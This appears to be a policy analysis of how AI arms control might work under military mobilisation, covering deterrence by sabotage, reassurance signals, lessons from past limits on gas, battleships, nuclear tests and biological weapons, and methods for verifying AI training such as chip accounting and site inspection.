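A weapon that fails unpredictably can kill the troops who use it, so officers have their own reasons to demand testing, even without a treaty or trust in a rival. This leads to restraint only if they can recognise an unreliable system and have the authority to reject it.

The West Point cadets trusted well-tested AI more, which is some evidence that soldiers care about reliability. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and others they interviewed wanted places where officers could safely experiment. If the military is slow to adopt AI because soldiers distrust it, testing can speed up adoption.

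Caution may also help a country over a longer period. A July 2026 analysis from RAND, an American research organisation, argues that even a modest advantage in managing risk could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. This is more plausible if AI failures are frequent and spread widely. If they are rare, the country that skipped testing may keep its lead.

Professional interest does not always lead military officers to accept safeguards, as the history of locks on nuclear weapons shows. These locks, called permissive action links, stop anyone from using a weapon without a code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles, was reluctant to adopt them because a lock might delay a launch. Commanders wanted weapons that would always work when ordered, while civilian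 leaders worried more about weapons going off without an order. The same disagreement could easily arise over an AI system that stops and asks for confirmation.

Reliability can also make a commander more willing to use a weapon. Anthropic's objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons, for example, would no longer apply once a model was reliable enough. In a war such as Ukraine's, a drone that arrives late can lead to more deaths than a faulty one. Commanders who have publicly refused an AI tool as unsafe are also much harder to find than commanders who have asked for more AI tools, although such refusals would often stay private.

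Professional interest therefore mainly supports limits on use, such as keeping a drone out of towns until its makers have shown that it can recognise civilians. It does little to support limits on development, because armed forces generally buy a general-purpose model after a company has trained it, and their contracts are small next to what the companies invest. One measure of whether professional interest restrains use is how many AI systems military testers stop or send back. It would not be doing so if testers approved every system for several years, including some that later failed in ways the tests should have caught.

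### Fewer parties to an agreement

If governments controlled the decisive AI systems, an agreement on their development would need fewer parties. Suppose each party has a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all comply would be about 35 per cent with ten developers and 81 per cent with two governments. These numbers are invented, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging teams similarly lowers the risk of disaster.

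Governments might also guard the models better. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax". A promise to slow down is worth less if a third country can steal the model and keep developing it. State control does not guarantee secrecy, though. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project, a secret military programme.

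Full state ownership may not be necessary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies. They think ordinary arms control would fail because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would see too many of a country's military and economic secrets. The cartel would instead make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to gain access to government customers and avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

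Separate hardware would help with limits on use, because an inspector could at least tell which systems the limits covered. But it conflicts with how armed forces now buy AI. The Pentagon adopts commercial models partly to avoid building its own, and it would lose some of that advantage if it needed separate hardware.

Over time, falling costs could undermine any arrangement that depends on there being few parties. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens after a developer demonstrates a dangerous capability. In the model, hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the capability worth acquiring. State control might therefore keep bargaining manageable for some years, but the governments would then have to persuade or police many others.

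A government that takes AI seriously may also race harder. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the best outcomes involve a US government that is very alert to AI, but that the worst outcomes are close to the best ones. *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, in the Washington Examiner, summarises a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who warn that a race to superintelligence could undermine liberal democracy as well as raise the risk of great-power war.

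The argument that state control can support restraint is therefore stronger for the development of AI than for its use. State ownership of models would remove one existing check on use, because no supplier like Anthropic could object. The argument would fail on development, where it matters most, if a government took over its leading laboratories and then sped up their work while refusing all inspection.

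Another problem with a state-run project, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), is that other countries would see an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence as a threat to their survival and would try to stop it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, propose an alternative that relies on that reaction. They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to build superintelligence for itself can expect rivals to sabotage the project. Since every leading state can do this to the others, each has a reason not to try.

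Sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, keep data centres away from cities and eventually verify what rivals are building. They expect that without these measures, competition would make states accept greater risks.

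Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A country that achieved this might turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, or lose control of the result. They argue that rivals would have both the motive and the means to intervene, because today's frontier data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to hide underground. Iran's 2026 strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf confirm that such buildings are vulnerable, although they were part of an existing war and were not aimed at stopping a dangerous model.

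A small calculation shows what the threat has to achieve. Let V be what a state would gain from dominance, compared with accepting a balance of power. Let q be the probability that rivals stop its project, and L its loss if they do. Trying for dominance is worth (1 − q)V − qL, so holding back is at least as good when

q ≥ V/(V + L)

If L equals V, sabotage must succeed half the time. If L is a tenth of V, it must succeed about 91 per cent of the time, and if L is zero, it must always succeed. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, think L is close to zero. A state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or suffers sabotage, so it might as well keep going.

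Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by hardening its facilities. This is a fair point, but it claims only that the threat would slow the race, while the original proposal was supposed to prevent it.

Critics most often target the red lines. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so a state could advance by small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a clear enough line and that vague threats can also deter. For example, it is unclear how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be before Washington responded with nuclear weapons,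 and no rival has tested that threshold.

Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, as a reason why China might not dare to sabotage an American data centre. If this vague threat deters attacks on power grids, it may well deter attacks on data centres too. China could then reasonably prefer the risk of being dominated later to the risk of nuclear war now.

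Detection is another weakness of the proposal. Companies may learn to spread training across many sites, and observers who can see a data centre still cannot tell what its models can do. In *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis accepts that states will not remain passive but argues that the proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. He has also argued that recursion could take days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. A government could not be sure which estimate was right until it was too late to change policy.

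The two sides also disagree about whether attribution, the victim's ability to tell who attacked it, is necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it isn't, because anonymous sabotage stops a project as well as any other sabotage. This is true of a single attack, but a training run that fails for no apparent reason looks like bad engineering. An attack can deter the victim from repeating what provoked it only if the victim realises that the attack was deliberate and knows what the provocation was.

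Escalation may be the hardest problem, and mobilisation could make it worse. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want data centres to stay vulnerable, but NSPM-11 calls for secure ones. A government that believes it is mobilising for war is very unlikely to leave its most valuable computers open to attack for the sake of stability.

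Some of the fear behind MAIM may be misplaced. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that advanced AI is unlikely to let any state destroy a well-prepared nuclear force or block its missiles, because the defender can use decoys, disconnect systems from networks and move weapons around. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state would have less reason to attack a rival's data centres. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so even a false belief that a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence could start a war.

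Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could support limits on developing the most advanced AI, but it doesn't address drones, targeting or human approval of strikes. The case for it would be much weaker if one country openly began using AI to improve AI autonomously and no rival threatened to intervene. No state is known to have publicly adopted MAIM, so the best evidence for it so far is reasoning about incentives.

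### What it would take to reassure a rival

A leading state could also try to make rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other states that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. The aim is to protect the United States, since a rival that expected to be trampled might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

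Partial reassurance can be enough to keep the rival from attacking. The rival will expect to be trampled only if it believes that AI can give one country overwhelming power, that the United States will get that power, and that Washington would then use it to trample others. If it gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, it should put its chance of being trampled at 12.5 per cent. If being trampled would be five times as bad as a war, attacking first would make sense only when that chance was above 20 per cent. A rival already certain of the first two points would attack if it put the third at 50 per cent, but not if Washington could bring that estimate below 20 per cent.

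An aggressive state can easily make empty promises, so Patell and Guest concentrate on signals that carry a loss for the sender. Let V be what an aggressive state would gain by trampling its rival, and m the loss attached to its signal. If the signal is a promise that "ties its hands", the state loses m only if it breaks the promise. Trampling is then worth V − m and keeping the promise is worth 0, so even an aggressive state keeps its word when m is at least V.

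Paying m in advance does not have the same effect. Trampling is then worth V − m and holding back is worth −m, so trampling is better by V, however large the payment. An aggressive state would also be willing to pay to look peaceful, because it has the most to gain from avoiding an early attack.

| Signal | Example | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty | Lost reputation if the state breaks the vow | Useful, but too weak alone |
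| Sunk cost | Money spent now on making models follow rules | The money, whatever happens later | Poor, since an aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Continued funding for that work | Future spending, whatever happens later | Poor, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | AI chips kept abroad but used remotely | Loss of the chips if the state breaks its promise | Among the more promising, but politically difficult |
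| Foreclosure guarantee | Models or weapons that cannot be used for a first strike | Useful research and military freedom | Fully reassuring if rivals could verify it, which they cannot yet do |

Any penalty that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer. A state that dominated the world might also stop caring about its reputation, or use force to recover its chips.

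Some measures could start sooner. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want a model to behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, reduce secrecy towards Congress about AI-derived weapons, or require consultation with Congress before a first strike. A consultation requirement would limit a president's freedom of action and would need careful drafting. One earlier bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not cover an automated attack that lasted only a few hours.

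Patell and Guest think that probably none of these near-term measures would be enough alone, though several together might be. They also warn that some could backfire. For example, revising Directive 3000.09 to show restraint might lead rivals to think the Pentagon knew about a new capability. The more drastic ideas would require much more technical work. Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, for instance, would have to detect an attack without being fooled by either side. Permissive action links are only a partial precedent, because they control which people can launch a weapon, not whether the country can.

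A change of government is probably the most serious obstacle in practice. Any rival that relied on the Biden administration's list of forbidden uses of AI would have learned from President Trump's repeal of it how briefly such a promise can last. Because NSPM-11 bars suppliers from blocking military uses, a model trained to refuse to violate another country's sovereignty would need Washington's consent, which a later administration could withdraw.

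"Restraint" in this sense mostly limits how AI is used. The United States could keep its promise while building more capable AI as fast as it liked, and reassured rivals might object less. Only guarantees not to build certain capabilities would limit development. The strategy would fail if a leading state accepted burdensome, verified constraints and its rivals kept preparing to attack.

Other researchers would rely less on promises. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining mutual restraint and assurance with resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts resilience first. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic, and it can build that resilience without asking anyone to trust it. This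 strategy is a way to avoid war but doesn't limit AI, since the country could keep developing it at full speed.

### Whether a lead buys time for caution

Supporters of a fast American build-up often claim that it would make caution possible later, because a country well ahead of its rivals could pause to test a dangerous AI system and still finish first. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this when everyone's capabilities are public, because the leader then chooses more safety as its lead grows.

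That result depends on the leader knowing how far ahead it is, and leaders rarely feel secure in their lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched recent American reasoning models. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describe "something of a panic" in the United States, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call". That July, CNAS (2025) warned that other countries could gradually narrow the gap if Washington focused mainly on protecting its technology.

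Extra testing can also use up a short lead quickly. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025. If the leader had spent two extra months testing each of three models in a year, one after another, and China had added no tests of its own, the lead would have been gone. According to Lawfare, AI competition also has no finish line, so a leader may never be able to decide that it has won and is free to slow down.

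The leader may also prefer to use its advantage to get further ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. Anyone who believes this will think that the leader gives up the most by pausing when its lead is largest.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether extra time would be safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, because states may misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. His argument is stronger where the danger is an accident. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which governments in a hurry have seldom offered their rivals.

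A lead therefore gives a government an opportunity for caution, which it may or may not take. If it did, it would limit development voluntarily, and only for as long as it felt safe. A leading country that shortened its tests even as its advantage grew would be evidence against the claim.

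## What past arms limits required, and whether AI meets the conditions

Urgency has both destroyed arms limits and helped to create them. Germany evaded a ban on poison gas less than nine months after the First World War began. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests about nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Whether a limit lasted often depended on practical matters, such as whether a state could detect cheating by its rival.

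### Poison gas in two world wars

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The pressure for limits was largely financial, because Tsar Nicholas II, who called the conference, was struggling to pay for artillery as modern as his rivals'. Gas was easy to give up, since no army had a gas shell worth using. The American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to sign partly because he saw no point in banning a weapon nobody had tested. The declaration provided for no inspectors and applied only in wars between states that had accepted it.

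By 1915 the armies on the Western Front were stuck in trenches, and a weapon that could clear a trench had become very valuable. On 22 April German troops near Ypres opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany had promised not to use projectiles whose "sole" object was to spread such gas, but it could claim to have kept its word because a cylinder is not a projectile. It had already fired shells that combined an irritant with shrapnel, so that spreading gas was not their only object. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months later. By 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 people, according to the usual estimate.

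The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but let states keep stocks, and many ratified it on condition that they could retaliate. It had no inspectors either. Yet armies hardly used gas on European battlefields in the Second World War, although the United States made over 100,000 tonnes of it and Germany had about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked. (This restraint applied only to combat. Germany murdered people with gas in its extermination camps on an enormous scale.)

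The military need for gas was at least as great in the Second World War as in 1915. Britain planned to spray mustard gas on German invaders in 1940, and in July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study using gas against Germany. They advised against it, largely because Germany would reply in kind. Hitler received a similar warning in 1943, when the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. Ambros was wrong, so in this case overestimating an enemy encouraged restraint, whereas the belief in a "missile gap" in the 1950s encouraged an arms build-up.

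Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used gas in China, and neither victim could retaliate. This suggests that fear of retaliation mattered more than the law. Gas was also less useful to fast-moving armies, which would have had to fight in masks on ground they had contaminated.

The ban on gas needed no inspectors because soldiers generally know when they are under gas attack. But soldiers under attack from a drone cannot tell whether a person approved the target, so they would not know if the enemy had broken a rule requiring human control of weapons.

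### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

The treaty had no inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes internal records showing that governments expected spies and newspapers to be enough to detect violations, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Spies could miss a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but the British Admiralty did not think a small excess mattered.

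The same governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, so only inspections could have checked such limits. The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that inspections were possible. But Britain would not accept them at home, because they would have revealed how little ammunition it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

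The limit on capital ships held until the mid-1930s, though navies spent more on other kinds of ship. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 1934, and its obligations ended two years later. The treaty did not survive the return of serious rivalry. But unlike the French troops at Ypres, who had almost no warning, Japan's rivals had two years' notice.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and both governments sometimes broadcast them on public radio to save time. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link. This was easy to agree to because neither side had to give up a weapon or verify the other's compliance.

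A test ban was harder because the United States and the Soviet Union, which had been negotiating since 1958, could not agree about underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. That summer the two governments agreed to ban only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

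The crisis probably gave both leaders the will to finish, but it did not solve the problem of inspection, so their agreement covered only what they could already check. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons, since both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to join, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964.

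Timing also matters for the argument that fear produces restraint. The dangerous part of the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and the agreements followed during a calmer period. Leaders may not get such a pause in a war that lasts for years.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it when the United States already had nuclear weapons. Military pressure to keep the weapons was therefore weak when states agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. But it allowed work on the same organisms for peaceful or protective purposes and had no inspections. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

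The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation only in 1992.

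In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose secrets from American biodefence work and drug companies. An agreement can therefore fail without wartime urgency if weapons work is easy to disguise as civilian work and states are unwilling to open their laboratories.

### Five conditions

The cases suggest five conditions that help a limit to last.

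| Limit | Modest military value | Clear line | Few parties | Fear of retaliation | Checking without exposing secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | In 1899, but not by 1915 | No | No | Weak, as Germany had the strongest chemical industry | Yes, victims notice an attack | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Gas in the Second World War | Partly | Yes | No | Strong between the main powers in Europe | Yes, victims notice an attack | Mostly held in Europe |
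| Capital ships, 1922 | No | Yes | Yes | Strong, as rivals could build too | Yes | Held until the mid-1930s |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Partly, as states could test underground | Yes | Three to begin with | Strong | Yes | Held among its members |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Disputed | No | No | Weak | No | The Soviet Union cheated for almost 20 years |

No case fully met every condition. The Washington treaty limited the most prized weapon of its day, so a weapon's modest military value makes agreement easier but isn't essential. A clear line and a safe way to check compliance look more important, because all three limits that lasted for a time had both. Five cases chosen for their differences cannot prove this, and the judgements in the table are fairly rough.

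War affects some of the conditions more than others. It can greatly change a weapon's value within months, as it did with gas, but it does not usually make a vague limit clearer or a hidden programme easier to detect.

Domestic politics also affects when states can agree. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises Vaynman's 2026 book, which argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A new leader in Washington or Beijing may therefore make an agreement possible even if the present governments never reach one, though a new leader could also abandon an existing limit.

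### Showing enough, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle to arms control is inspection itself. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping the agreement, but it may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit in a war. If no level of openness is both revealing enough and safe enough, the states will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

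By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Letting inspectors into that office could have got him killed. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

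Their model has a state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the watching state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. The programme costs k, and δ is again the weight a state gives to the next period. S is what the two states together would save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is how much better off a cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment. An agreement can deter secret cheating if

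δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater would lose it.

Inspections also must not reveal so much that the inspecting state expects to gain more from attacking or arming itself than from keeping the agreement.

Suppose the disputed issues are worth 10 in total. A conflict would leave the watching state with 5 and the other with 3, but a successful secret programme would raise the 3 to 8. S is then 2 and G is 5. With δ at 0.9 and k at 0.1, the model gives these results:

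| Chance that a secret programme succeeds in each period | Chance of detection needed, if inspections expose no other secrets | Most that inspections may improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 22% |
| 30% | 56% | 12% |
| 40% | 91% | 2% |

These invented numbers illustrate why speed is a problem. If states can build a weapon faster, inspectors need to see more, but there is less that the inspected state can safely show them. AI mobilisation is an attempt to develop and field military AI faster, so it could undermine an agreement in both ways, even if nobody intended to cheat.

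Better inspection methods can sometimes ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was banned but did not reveal its other technical details. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device used under the treaty, which measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. They point out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement. Researchers can partly trace how a model produces its answers, but not well enough to prove to a suspicious government that the model lacks a particular ability.

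Coe and Vaynman's theory explains agreements that limit building weapons better than agreements that limit using them. European armies did not need to inspect one another's gas stocks in 1943 because each side could see whether the other used gas.

### When civilian and military technology look alike

Most technology has both civilian and military uses, but some dual-use technology is much harder to limit. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to how easily an observer can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the versions look alike, but that access will expose many unrelated secrets if the technology is used everywhere.

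Warships are widely used but easy to tell from cargo ships, so states could limit them without inspections. Limits on nuclear technology do require inspections, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But states tend to keep nuclear sites separate from other facilities, so an inspector who visits one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why West Germany could accept nuclear inspections in the late 1960s, despite worrying about industrial espionage.

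Arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is widely used, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Of the 24 military technologies they examined, they put five in this zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space systems. Only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one.

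Changes in how a technology is deployed can make it easier to limit, sometimes by accident. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because they launched missiles and civilian rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s most missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still flew from large, well-known sites. The SALT I agreement of 1972 then limited missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that missile sites now looked different from space launch sites. Both probably mattered. If the visible difference helped, governments could make AI easier to limit by building military systems differently from civilian ones.

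In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI itself in the dead zone. They reject the popular proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors might need to see a frontier model's algorithms, training data and plans for use. AI may also push other technologies into the zone. For example, an autonomous warship needs no cabins or life support, so it could look much more like a cargo ship.

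There is reason for caution in applying Vaynman and Volpe's theory to AI. Their study deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, yet they now describe AI as that kind of technology. Their conclusion about AI therefore goes beyond the cases they tested.

The type of limit also matters, because inspectors have to tell military from civilian AI only if the agreement treats them differently. A cap on the computing power used in any training run would apply to both a chatbot and a military planning system, so inspectors would need to know the size of the run but not its purpose. This would make limits on development easier to check than most limits on use. But states would also have to give up civilian benefits, which they did not have to do when they scrapped battleships.

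### How AI measures up

AI meets the five conditions unevenly. AI that guides drones under jamming has high military value, and a state at war would be very unlikely to give it up. Letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons has low or even negative military value, because leaders have little wish to hand over that decision. The military value of the next frontier model is uncertain, but leaders who believe it will be decisive will act on that belief.

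A clear line is easier to draw for development than for use. An agreement could cap the computing used in a training run, though the parties would have to keep lowering the cap as better algorithms achieved more with the same computing. A rule requiring "human control" of weapons would be hard to check, because an officer might study a target for ten minutes or two seconds before approving it, and the weapon would look the same in either case.

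Few states and companies can train frontier models, so the number of parties is fairly favourable to an agreement for now, though that may change. Anthropic estimated that open-source models and foreign programmes would match its Mythos model within 6 to 18 months (quoted by Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Software for small drones already has far too many makers for an agreement like the Washington treaty.

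Retaliation is possible in both cases, but it would work slowly for training. An army can answer an enemy's autonomous drones with its own within months. A country that discovers a rival's forbidden training run can resume its own training, but it will start behind. Early detection therefore matters more for limits on development, and violations of those limits also leave better physical evidence.

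| Question | Large training site | Copied model | Software update in a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders find it? | Usually, from its buildings, power lines and cooling | Rarely | No |
| What could an inspector measure? | The number of chips and the power they use | The file, if the owner hands it over | The code, if the owner opens the weapon |
| Would that show what it is for? | No | Only partly, through tests | Perhaps, until the next update |
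| How quickly can the owner change it? | Months or years to build | Minutes or hours to copy | Often minutes to install |

A site with 100,000 advanced AI chips is hard to hide because it might draw about 140 megawatts, assuming each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. The model trained there may consist of a trillion numbers, which at one byte each would take up one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Once the model exists, restraint on its use depends on controlling copies that satellites cannot detect. Updates to weapons are even harder to control, because a drone's owner could remove the requirement for human approval within hours of the drone passing inspection.

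### Three ways to check AI development

Researchers have mostly proposed verifying limits on AI development by tracking chips, inspecting sites or checking the computing itself. No international agreement on AI yet relies on any of these methods.

Chip accounting would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. This is realistic because very few factories, mainly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would then try to locate a random sample of the registered chips. If 5 per cent were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time, whether the register listed 10,000 chips or 10 million. Sampling would not find chips that were never registered.

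Chip accounting is the closest of the three to being ready. Companies already keep sales records, and Nvidia has reportedly developed optional software that estimates where a chip is. But a register would have to cover chips already sold, and chips can easily disappear even under existing export controls. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) notes that Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips. It also cites a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services. A register would therefore have to record who uses a chip as well as where it is. China would also have to declare the chips it makes itself.

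**Site inspection** would start with satellite images and electricity records, then move to visits to count the chips and read power meters. The meter readings would show the most computing the site could have done. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, so the main obstacle is getting permission. Inspectors could also learn about a company's chip layout, cooling and security, though screens and agreed routes could hide some of this.

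Inspectors would still not know whether a site was training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Large training runs used to have a fairly recognisable pattern, with thousands of chips working in step and constantly exchanging data. Training is becoming harder to recognise because developers now also improve models by having them produce and score huge numbers of answers, which looks more like ordinary use.

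**Checks on computing workloads** are meant to answer that question. In a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They could do this inside a sealed computer that reported only whether the developer had kept the rules. In principle, the check would reveal little else, like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory.

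It is also the least ready. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and inspectors must allow for this without leaving room for fraud. Both governments would have to trust the sealed computer, even though each has excellent hackers. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified several promising approaches, including separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, but warned that researchers had yet to build or properly test many of the technologies.

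None of these methods reveals much about a small model in a drone. To check limits on use, states would have to rely mainly on military records, shared test standards, captured weapons and evidence from attacks. Records of who approved a strike might work within one army or between allies, but few commanders would let an enemy see how they choose targets.

### When training moves behind military fences

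Mobilisation would damage the three methods to different degrees. Chip accounting would probably survive best. If a defence ministry refused to say where its chips were, inspectors could still compare the number leaving the factories with the number in civilian hands. They could then estimate how many the ministry held, but they would not know what it was doing with them. A company could also explain away a large shortfall by saying that its missing chips were on military work.

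A large classified data centre would still be visible to satellites, though a government could spread the computing across several military bases. On-site inspections would be much harder. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be mildest at civilian sites with few other secrets, and worst at sites run by the armed forces. At a military site, the room used to train a permitted model may be next to one used to process intelligence on the inspecting country.

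Workload checks might stop completely, because they need records from inside the computer and no intelligence agency would willingly connect a rival's monitoring device to a top-secret network. A sealed, one-way device might solve this, but the agency's security staff, who must assume that it contains a trap, would have to approve it.

This weakens the argument that state control would help by reducing the number of parties, because a limit is little use if neither government can see what the other is doing. In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe assume that major advances will stay fairly visible because AI development will remain mostly commercial. Company announcements, job changes and press leaks now reveal a great deal, but military classification would make many of those disclosures a crime.

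Mobilisation has not yet gone that far in the United States, where the Pentagon mainly buys models that companies have already trained. Using a model in secret does not hide the site where a company trained it, so military adoption can grow without making limits on frontier training impossible to verify. NSPM-11's plan for secure data centres could change this if the government used the centres to train frontier models as well as run them. To keep an agreement possible, a government could leave large training runs at civilian sites and use classified sites only to run models.

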